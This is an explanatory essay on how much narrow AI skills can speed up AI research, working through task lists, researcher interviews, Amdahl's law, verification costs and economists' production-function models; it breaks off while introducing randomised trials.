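# Which narrow AI skills speed up AI research, and whether general intelligence is needed

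## What AI research consists of, task by task

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces more capable AI models. At companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the main product is the large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to act as an assistant. Researchers there try to make the next model better or cheaper by changing the network's design, its training data, the training procedure, or the software that runs the finished model for customers.

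AI systems now do a good part of this work, mostly as coding agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. These agents beat experts at some research tasks and fail at others that an experienced colleague would manage. People disagree about what this means for the speed of research as a whole. The gains may stay modest until AI can do everything a good researcher does, or skill at a few time-consuming tasks may be enough for large gains. Which is right depends on what the tasks are, how long they take and how they depend on one another.

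### One idea, from proposal to adoption

In an ordinary language model, the attention mechanism compares every word of a text with every other word, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A model with sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons, which saves computing power but may reduce accuracy. Researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether the trade is worthwhile. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) used this change as a sample task when interviewing eight AI researchers for the research organisation Epoch AI. The researchers' descriptions of their working days give a fair idea of what each step of the research involves.

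First, someone has to choose an idea to test, because a team usually has more than it can try. The choice draws on research judgement, which researchers often call taste. This is skill in choosing problems and experiments, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to stop.

The researcher then designs a test. In Owen's version, the researcher takes a model that has already been trained, replaces its attention mechanism, trains it a little further and measures its performance. The researcher still has to decide many details, such as how small the test model can be and which score to use. A careless design can make the later work useless. For example, if the sparse model gets less training than the ordinary model it is compared with, a lower score is no evidence against sparse attention.

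Then the researcher writes and debugs the code. Owen separates prototype engineering, which produces a first working version, from performance engineering, which makes a working version run faster or use less memory. Sparse attention needs both, because code that skips half the comparisons can still run slowly if it uses the chips badly. One interviewee expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. Another had spent at least a month on different variants of sparse attention.

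Researchers then have to run the code on the company's experiment compute, the computing power available for trying out ideas rather than serving customers or training the final model. A small test may fit on one machine, while a large one runs on a cluster of thousands of processors, and somebody must reserve them, submit the job and investigate network faults. One of Owen's interviewees tracked training jobs by hand in a spreadsheet and consulted the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. Researchers running small experiments barely mentioned this kind of work.

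An engineer watches the job while it runs, because a machine may stop working or the model's error may start rising when it should fall. The sooner the engineer notices, the less chip time the team wastes.

When the run ends, the researcher analyses the result. If the sparse model scores a little worse, the idea may be bad, the code may contain a mistake, or the difference may be chance. One interviewee said the hardest bugs are those that give no error message, only wrong numbers. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the interviews, describes another interviewee who had the same worry about delegating work to an agent. He or she asked whether anyone should conclude that a method is bad when the agent reports that it failed but the agent's code does not compile.

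The last task is deciding whether to scale up. Results on small models do not always carry over to large ones, and a larger test takes chips away from other ideas. If sparse attention passes that test too, the team builds it into the core training run, which produces the next flagship model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own research, describes much the same process and adds that a failure at any step can constrain the whole process.

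In real projects, researchers move back and forth between these steps. A researcher who finds an odd result in the analysis goes back to form a hypothesis about its cause and runs a small experiment to check it, so an afternoon of "debugging" may contain a little of every other step.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Seven steps are too few to track automation, because AI may handle one half of a step easily and the other half not at all. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a much more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho.

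They complained that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure. Some extrapolate the growth of computing power, and others the time horizon published by METR, an evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. But the test tasks behind such numbers leave out much of the job. They include work like adapting a small language model, but not coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. A list of everything researchers do would at least show which parts of the job a rising score covers.

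The list has over sixty tasks in six phases. The phase descriptions below follow OpenAI's summary, and the last column shows where the sparse attention project fits in each phase.

| Phase | Work it covers | In the sparse attention project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Pick the idea over its rivals; later, commit a large run to it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Settle the test model, the comparison and the score |
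| Build | Code and datasets | Write and debug the new attention code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Submit the job, watch it, restart it after a fault |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out whether a low score comes from the idea or a bug |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Tell colleagues what happened and what to do next |

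Economists who study automation can already use O\*NET, the US occupational database, which describes the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks, the first of which is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That description covers both inventing sparse attention and restarting a crashed computing job, so anyone working from O\*NET would have to give both the same automation score.

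Epoch AI's breakdown is much more detailed. It divides the "Run" phase into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping the service to customers reliable. It splits monitoring further, into tasks such as watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and restoring a run to a healthy state. Owen's interviewees had described the same work more plainly, as spotting a cluster fault in the middle of training, resolving errors, and reading logs to see how far the run had got. A single score for "monitoring" would hide the difference between reading logs, which is repetitive, and deciding whether a bump in the error curve will pass by itself, which takes experience.

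Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They made especially fine divisions among tasks that involve taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do at them.

The authors rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it. The last column shows roughly what each level would look like for watching a training run.

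| Rating | Meaning | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy, but changes neither how the work goes nor who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes the script that plots the logs |
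| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent lists suspicious readings and the engineer decides what to do about each |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An agent watches overnight and proposes a restart, which the engineer approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent watches, restarts the run and carries on |

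The rating records who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Moving a task from 2 to 3 may save a different amount of time than moving it from 4 to 5, so an average rating of 3 across the list cannot be converted into an estimate of how many times faster research goes.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that within months Anthropic had used the list to rate its internal work and OpenAI had used it to sort what its agents do. The list's authors compiled it from published literature and brainstorming, and they call the ratings quite subjective. Epoch AI publishes posts in this series as their authors' views, not its own. Under "Decide", the list covers which experiment to run next, whether to commit large amounts of compute to a project and what to ship to the main model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it omits safety decisions,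 such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

The number of tasks is also partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 of its own tasks into 378 categories at the finest level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Half of all tasks automated" can mean different things on a list of sixty and a list of 378, and it doesn't mean half of all working hours on either list.

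A deeper problem is that the list describes how people do research, and an AI system might reach the same result another way. For example, human researchers write memos to share findings, but AI systems with better ways of sharing information might never need to. Epoch AI concedes that if progress came through routes unlike present human research, a list of human tasks would miss it completely. So a low rating on a task is weak evidence of a bottleneck unless the task is known to be necessary.

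### What eight researchers said in 2024

Owen's hour-long interviews are older than the list, but they give a rough sense of how researchers spend their time, which the list does not. Four of the eight interviewees had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source models. The others worked in areas such as network design, improving models after their main training, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network).

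Six of the eight stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were vital. A project on an uninteresting question stays uninteresting even if the team executes it well. Planning and forming hypotheses seemed to take little separate time, though. Engineering and debugging took much longer, and all eight called them important. They remained central even for senior people, who either did the engineering or managed those who did.

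Researchers differed on how much time an AI would save if it could do the sparse attention task by itself. One estimated 60% of their working time. Another, who thought the task too simple to represent real research, guessed hours or days out of a project of several months. A third estimated that debugging makes up about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts. These are recollections from a handful of people in different jobs, and Owen named measuring actual hours as the natural next step. The researchers' agreement that ideas are quick and implementation is slow is more convincing than any of the percentages.

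Their forecasts were more accurate about what would be automated than about how quickly. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, which is largely what happened. Only two expected agents that could carry out experiments from a plain-language description within that time, and one of the two pessimists called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The obstacles that the eight listed were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Coding agents have made more progress on these in some kinds of work than in others.

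### Narrow skills, jagged profiles and general intelligence

A narrow skill is the ability to do one kind of task well, regardless of how well the system does other tasks. A system has a jagged capability profile when it does better than experts on some tasks and worse than novices on others. General intelligence here means the ability to do every cognitive task in a field, including new ones, about as well as a skilled person. This is weaker than some definitions because it covers only one field, so a system could have general intelligence for AI R&D and still be a poor contract lawyer.

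AI performance varies widely between research tasks wherever they are scored separately. In OpenAI's November 2026 figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of a smaller open model rated how independently AI did each part of their own work, on a scale from 1 to 5. They put experimentation and deployment at level 4, where AI works independently towards goals that people set, and the design of network architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, where AI follows a procedure that people have specified. Owen's interviewees expected a similar pattern, with operations easier for AI than design. But OpenAI's poor result on inference code suggests that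 "engineering" should not be treated as one skill that AI either has or lacks.

Nobody has a good rule for predicting which tasks AI does best. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that agents do best on software tasks whose results are easy to check and which need few new ideas. That sounds right, but *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, which tried to explain AI's uneven performance using measurable properties of tasks, found little or no support for any of the hypotheses it tested. It attributes this mostly to limits of the dataset and the method.

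A jagged system differs from a narrow one. Narrow systems have helped AI research for years. AutoML tools, for instance, can only choose among models and tune training settings automatically. A coding agent runs on a general-purpose model, which can also summarise a novel or plan a holiday, but that range does not amount to general intelligence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test by Kelly Hong in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

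If a coding agent doubles a research team's speed, general intelligence was not necessary for the doubling. But a program trained only on code might not have done as well. The agent may write good research code partly because it was also trained on text about statistics, hardware and how people phrase vague requests.

### The argument in five premises

The case that uneven skills are enough runs as follows.

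1. AI research divides into tasks.
2. AI greatly speeds up some of those tasks.
3. The tasks it speeds up take up much of the work.
4. The remaining tasks do not hold everything back.
5. Computing power does not hold everything back either.

Therefore a large research speedup does not require general intelligence.

Here, research speedup means how many times faster AI methods improve with AI help than without it. Uplift is a narrower measure of how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it on the same work. Premise 2 concerns uplift and the conclusion concerns research speedup, so premises 3 to 5 have to connect the two. The argument leaves "large" undefined, but premises 4 and 5 are much harder to defend for a tenfold speedup than for a doubling.

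Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, does not expect AI systems to be as smart as people in all ways by 2028, but he thinks they can be transformative without that, according to a summary of Will Douglas Heaven's interview *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

One of Owen's interviewees gave a good reason to doubt Premise 1. This researcher argued that when you build something new, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision you have to make helps you understand the problem, so someone who hands over the coding may analyse the results worse. But research groups already divide the work. Senior researchers often supply an idea and juniors carry it out, which suggests that the parts can be separated. The objection probably holds for some exploratory projects but not for a lot of routine ones.

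Whether premise 3 holds depends on when the work is measured. The 2024 interviews support it for research before capable agents. But OpenAI observes that as automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. A survey of working hours at a heavily automated laboratory could therefore find people spending most of their day on planning and judgement, even if coding had once been much of the work. The relevant share is the one from before the speedup.

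On premise 4, the interviews point in the opposite direction. Forming a hypothesis takes few hours, but every project needs one. If AI makes implementation nearly effortless, a team still needs somebody to decide what to implement, and a thousand fast experiments on a dull question are worth little. Evidence on this point is thin. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that AI could radically accelerate its own development, but they write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly those tasks would constrain progress.

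On premise 5, three of Owen's eight interviewees already saw compute as a possible obstacle. Agents need chips to run, and so do the experiments they propose. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this premise mixed. They also name two frictions that the five premises leave out. The first is that a large training run can take three months or more, and faster coding does not shorten it. The second is that discoveries tend to get harder to make as a field uses up its easy ones. This affects how long the speedup lasts more than whether AI speeds up research today.

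How much general intelligence would help also depends on which premise fails. If premise 5 is false and chips are the limit, a system with every skill of a human researcher would face the same shortage, though it might choose better experiments and get more out of each chip. If premise 4 is false because AI lacks judgement about what to try, then AI needs broader ability.

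## How faster tasks add up to faster research

Premises 3 and 4 concern how time saved on single tasks adds up to time saved on a whole project. If coding takes half of a project's hours and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes less than twice as fast, because the other half of the hours remains. Averaging the speedups would overstate the gain as roughly fivefold.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, so the rest limits the speed of the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, treating routine subtasks as the parallel part and novel ones, which need a person's thought, as the rest.

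The formula is easy to derive for tasks that people do one after another. Let *s* be a task's share of the total hours before AI, and suppose AI makes that task *a* times faster. The task now takes *s* ÷ *a* of the original total. Adding up the tasks gives the new total, and dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / Σ (*s* ÷ *a*)

where Σ means "add up over all tasks".

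The table applies this to a 100-hour project. The hours and speedups are hypothetical, though they loosely follow Owen's interviewees, who said implementation takes much longer than planning.

| Task | Hours before AI | Times faster with AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Monitoring runs | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Analysis | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Deciding what to do | 10 | 1 | 10 |
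| Communicating | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 35.5 |

The project goes 2.8 times faster. Even if coding, monitoring and analysis took no time, deciding and communicating would still take 20 hours, so the project could go at most 5 times faster.

Further progress in coding would add little here, because deciding and communicating now fill 56% of working time, up from 20%. Instant coding would save five more hours, and so would a tool that helped people decide twice as fast. Either change would raise the overall speedup from 2.8 to 3.3.

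*Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI forecasts, applies the law to a case where activities that AI barely helps make up just 1% of AI R&D. Even then, the work can go at most 100 times faster. The discussion acknowledges that this is too simple, because an AI that chose experiments very well could compensate for slow coding or slow runs.

That concession matters because Amdahl's law assumes that the team does the same project as before, only faster. A team that can code faster might instead do a different project, such as testing ten versions of sparse attention where it would once have tested two. Liang cites Gustafson's law for this possibility. The law, a well-known reply to Amdahl in computing, is that people with more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Liang thinks this gets more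 routine work done but does not speed up the novel part. Whether ten tests teach a team much more than two depends on how far extra experiments can replace careful thought about which experiment to run.

### Failed attempts and checking

The "10 times faster" for coding hides a lot, because an agent sometimes fails and somebody has to find out whether it did. Suppose a person hands over a task, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if the result is bad. Let *p* be the probability that the agent succeeds, and *c* the time spent checking, as a fraction of the time the task takes a person. If the person's time spent writing the request is negligible, the expected human time is

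*c* + (1 − *p*)

as a fraction of the original. The person always pays for the check, and pays for the full task whenever the agent fails. The speedup is 1 divided by this sum.

| | *p* = 50% | *p* = 80% | *p* = 95% | *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 5% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 10 | 20 |
| *c* = 10% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| *c* = 25% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| *c* = 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

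The agent saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*. When checking is quick, most of the gain comes as reliability approaches 100%. When checking is slow, even a perfect agent helps only moderately, since the speedup cannot exceed 1 ÷ *c*. A tenfold gain in coding needs something like 95% success, with checks that take a twentieth of the time the task would take without the agent. With 80% success and checks that take a tenth of that time, coding goes 3.3 times faster, and the hypothetical project described above goes 2.2 times faster instead of 2.8.

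*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, applied the same calculation to professional tasks from 44 occupations. In the 220 tasks analysed, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which makes *c* about 27%. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced its attempt about 90 times faster than the expert, and graders preferred it to a human expert's work 39% of the time. When the time for experts to review attempts and redo unsatisfactory ones is included, the speedup falls to 1.12. For the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the speedup was 0.87, so using it would have slowed the experts down. Current models are far better than either, but as long as the review takes 109 minutes, the speedup cannot exceed 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7, however good the attempt is.

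A person can also ask the agent to try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, independently of earlier ones, the expected number of checks is 1 ÷ *p* and the expected time is *c* ÷ *p*. Retrying is faster than falling back on manual work whenever *p* is greater than *c*, so by this arithmetic a task worth handing over once is worth handing over repeatedly. Patwardhan and colleagues put GPT-5's speedup with unlimited retries at 1.39. In practice, an agent that has misunderstood a task will often misunderstand it again, which wastes time. However, a person usually improves the request after seeing a failure and reviews the next attempt more quickly.

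A failed attempt is often usable. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The formula still adds the full manual time for every failed attempt. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculates the GDPval speedup for the full range of repair times. The speedup is 3.56 if repairs take no time, about 1.7 if each takes half the original time, and 1.12, the published figure, if every failure means starting again.

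When agents run in parallel, a person can supervise some while others work, so waiting takes up little human time. But if the person has to check everything, 1 ÷ *c* still limits output per person, no matter how many agents are running. Parallel attempts help much more when a computer can do the first check. If an agent succeeds half the time and an automatic test reliably picks out a good attempt, four independent attempts give a 94% chance that at least one is good. With a final human check at 10%, the speedup rises from 1.7 to 6.2. This is probably a large part of why agents help most with work whose results a program can test, such as making code run faster without changing its output.

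Human checks also miss errors. A missed bug may set research back by far more than the time needed to find it, for example if it makes a good idea score badly and the team abandons the idea. Lijo proposes weighing the minutes saved against the extra errors missed. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but misses three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to put right.

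Lijo also works out how much a sensible worker would check. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile until the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%. Above that rate, an improvement in the AI lets the worker spend less time checking, but about as many errors get through as before. So *c* is not constant but falls as trust in the agent rises, and misplaced trust lets more errors through. In a small test, Lijo had one AI model check financial summaries drafted by another. When the checker was told that 3% of drafts contained an error but the true figure was 30%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it was told the true rate, and 22.5% of the summaries went out with a wrong number. When it was told the true rate, no errors got through.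 The test used a single AI reviewer and planted errors, so it is poor evidence about how human researchers behave.

A team needs fewer checks if it lets a reliable agent do several steps before anybody looks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this as a chain of steps in which a person checks only the last one, and the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Say an agent writes the code for an experiment, runs it and plots the result, succeeding at each step 90% of the time. If a person checks every step and has the agent repeat failures, the three steps need 3.3 checks on average. If the person checks only the plot and has the agent repeat the whole chain after a failure, the chain succeeds 73% of the time and needs 1.4 checks on average. At 50% per step, checking only the plot would take eight checks on average,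 compared with six for checking every step. The two methods need the same number of checks at about 58% per step, so a small improvement that takes an agent past that level can change how the team organises the work.

It can therefore make sense to give an agent a step that a person does better, if the agent already does the steps before and after it. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other in the workflows of real occupations, though they used a language model to put the steps in order. They assume in their model that the final check reveals a failure anywhere in the chain. This assumption is doubtful in AI research, where a plot can look fine even when the code behind it is wrong.

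### When one kind of work can replace another

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function has a dial for how easily one input can replace another:

output = (*w*₁*x*₁^θ + *w*₂*x*₂^θ + …)^(1/θ)

Each *x* is the amount of one task that gets done, each *w* is the weight of that task, and the weights add up to 1. θ (theta) sets how easily one task can replace another. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − θ), which measures how much a team changes its mix of inputs when prices change. If σ is 0.5 and coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to deciding, the team will use about 0.5% more coding for each unit of deciding.

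Take two equally important tasks, each at level 1, and improve only the first.

| Elasticity σ | θ | Kind of average | Output if the first task rises to 100 | Output if it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | Ordinary | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 0 | Geometric | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a team can do without one of them. Better training data and a better network design might be substitutes if both lead to cheaper models. If AI helped only with the data, all the researchers could work on data.

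An elasticity of exactly 1 is the intermediate case. The team needs some of every input, but enough of one can always make up for a shortage of another.

When σ is below 1, every input is necessary, and no amount of one can raise output past a limit that the others set. Writing code and choosing what to code are probably like this. In the extreme case, σ = 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, as a car needs one chassis and four wheels. Economists call this a Leontief function.

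The published values of σ for research are mostly below 1, but they come from indirect evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median θ of about −1, and so a σ of about 0.5, across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that study measured how the contributions of different people combine in a team, and tasks may not combine in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 for tasks in AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from an economic model by Epoch AI, and values of this kind draw on estimates of how easily machines replace labour in the whole economy. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) describes a more direct estimate, an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human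 review. Estimates disagree even more about a separate quantity, the elasticity of substitution between researchers' labour and computing power.

### Moving people to the remaining tasks

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain in coding speeds up a project, assuming the people who used to write code spend the time saved on the project's other work. If they don't, and the project needs coding and deciding in fixed proportions, the gain seems to achieve nothing, because the scarcest input limits output and deciding is as scarce as before.

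A team of 20 that divides its time as in the first table has ten people coding, three monitoring, three analysing, two deciding what to test and two communicating. If AI speeds up the first three jobs and everyone keeps the same job, the coders produce ten times as much code, but the two people deciding what to test can handle no more projects than before. If people change jobs, the team needs fewer than three coders, and between five and six people can work on decisions. That is 2.8 times as many as before, and output rises by the same factor, as in Amdahl's law.

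A researcher who does every task can spend an hour saved on coding on thinking instead. In a large laboratory, the benefit of moving coders to choosing experiments depends on whether they are good at it. If research judgement is rare, moving them speeds up research less than the formula implies. A team may gain very little if only two of its members have good judgement and both already work full time.

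If σ is above 0, a team gains in another way as well, because it can use plenty of the cheap input to compensate for the expensive one. Researchers who can test ten versions of an idea need not agonise over which version to test. Jones derives the result for a team that divides a fixed budget as well as it can. For several tasks, with *s* as each task's original share of spending, his result becomes

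speedup = (Σ *s* ÷ *a*^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. The next table applies it to the same hypothetical project, treating shares of hours as shares of spending.

| Elasticity σ | Speedup with the gains assumed above | Ceiling if coding, monitoring and analysis cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 3.7 | 62 |
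| 1 | 4.5 | None |

The ceiling of 25 at σ = 0.5 comes from multiplying two gains. Moving everyone to deciding and communicating allows five times as much of that work, and an unlimited supply of code, monitoring and analysis makes each decision five times as productive.

The elasticity hardly matters for the moderate gains in the middle column, so anybody who expects AI to triple the speed of research can mostly ignore the dispute about it. But it determines whether a forecast of a 25-fold speedup is right, and the estimates are least reliable for speedups that large. They come from teams and economies with ordinary mixtures of inputs, and nobody has observed a laboratory with a thousand times more code per decision. The elasticity might well fall as the mixture becomes more lopsided, since researchers probably learn less from the thousandth variant of an experiment than from the tenth.

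### Tasks whose quality multiplies

So far the tasks have differed only in how much of each gets done. But some failures come from poor quality, and doing more of another task does not fix them. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

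Suppose an experiment has five steps, each with a quality between 0 and 1. Four are at 0.99 and the fifth, the choice of comparison, is at 0.5, so the product is 0.48. Perfecting the four good steps would raise it only to 0.50, while raising the poor one to 0.99 would bring it to 0.95. In the geometric average above, a large enough number can make up for a small one. Here quality can't exceed 1, so the good steps have almost no room to improve and the product depends mostly on the weakest step.

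For the same reason, a high average score can be misleading. In the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Jones observes that 98% is an excellent score on an exam, where the answers add up, but that a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly. A training run is somewhere in between. A slightly inefficient data loader wastes some money, but test questions that leak into the training data can invalidate the whole result.

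Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker divides the freed time among the remaining tasks and does them better. The benefit of automating a task thus depends on which others the firm has already automated, and it can be worth automating two tasks together when neither is worth automating alone. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the tasks exposed to AI are a poor guide to its effects. A researcher who no longer writes code could spend the day designing better comparisons, which would improve the weak step in the example. The extra hours would do little, however, if that step is weak because the researcher lacks skill rather than time.

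### Jones's model of research and development

Jones puts these pieces into a general model of research. A field advances by carrying out a fixed set of tasks, which combine through a CES function with θ below 0, so all of them are necessary. People can do every task. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some share of them, and their productivity varies by task. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The result depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and θ, which Jones calls the strength of the bottlenecks.

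His main examples assume that machines initially account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share in US data, and that θ is −1. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, research would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks and the equipment doing the rest did not improve, infinitely productive AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.44.

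Taking over more human tasks does far more. The figures below are for machines that are infinitely productive at whatever they do.

| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| About 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speedup doesn't require infinitely productive machines. If machines already do half of all research tasks and take over 80% of the rest, they need to become only about ten times more productive. But if they stayed at their present average productivity, research would go only 2.25 times faster even if they took over every human task. This is because machines in this example are only about four times as cost-effective as people, and the laboratory already has that advantage on half of the tasks.

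On Jones's numbers, a tenfold speedup needs AI that is extremely good at about half of what people still do, rather than AI that can do everything a researcher does. The required share depends heavily on θ. His formula gives about 30% if θ is −0.5, and 85% if the tasks go together in fixed proportions. At 85%, it is hard to imagine AI doing so much of the work without being fairly general within the field.

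Jones supports a low θ partly with historical examples. A computer can run in a minute a regression (a statistical fit of one quantity to others) that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes enormously improved human sight, yet astronomy and medicine still have plenty of unsolved problems. These examples are convincing evidence that a huge gain on one task need not transform a field, but weaker evidence about AI agents, which can do several connected tasks. Jones expects very large gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and much smaller gains where experiments dominate, as in particle physics. AI research combines coding, like software design, with large, expensive experiments, like particle physics.

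The model's other assumptions could also fail. It assumes that researchers are equally productive at every task, so freed coders immediately become competent judges of ideas. If they don't, the model is too optimistic. It also holds the budget and prices fixed and measures progress per dollar. A company that responds to better AI by spending ten times more will progress faster than the model predicts, unless the extra demand drives up chip prices or the wages of scarce researchers. Finally, the model calculates only the immediate speedup, which fades if discoveries get harder to make. Jones cites evidence that they have become harder to make in computer chips.

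### The weak-link argument for the whole economy

Jones's model builds on a broader argument about economic growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of automation, after textile looms, steam engines and computers. In its model, production consists of tasks with an elasticity below 1. Machines gradually take over more of these tasks, while the productivity of machines and people at each task stays constant. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the rest, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farm machinery made food much cheaper, for instance, but a restaurant meal still takes about as much labour as it did fifty years ago. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

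Charles Jones, a co-author of that paper along with Benjamin Jones, has since developed the idea with Christopher Tonetti. In their model, set out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), machines also improve at the tasks they do. They calculate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but automated no more tasks, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's result that improving at many tasks matters more than being very good at a few. The 87% figure deserves some caution because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks industries had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

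The weak-link argument fails if no slow human task is left to hold up the others. Aghion and colleagues therefore allow for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The argument also fails if the elasticity is 1 or more, or if researchers find a way to reach the same result without the slow task. For example, a laboratory that learned to predict the outcome of a large training run from very small ones would need fewer large runs, which would shrink the bottleneck even if each large run took as long as before.

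Much of the disagreement is about timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Charles Jones, forecasts annual growth of at least 30%, while Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger attributes the gap to automation arriving earlier than Jones assumes. A weak link holds back growth only until a machine can do the task, and the elasticity can't be used to predict when that will be.

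## Experiments that measure the time AI saves

The speedups in the 100-hour project above, ten times for coding and two times for analysis, were assumptions. Real figures are harder to get because nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. Experimenters have to estimate that time from similar work done without AI, and the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how similar the work is.

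Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is unreliable, because keen users may already be better programmers. Comparing the tasks one person does with and without AI is only slightly more reliable, because people tend to give AI the tasks that suit it. In a randomised trial, the experimenter randomly chooses which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody recorded. Any difference in time too large to be chance must then come from the AI.

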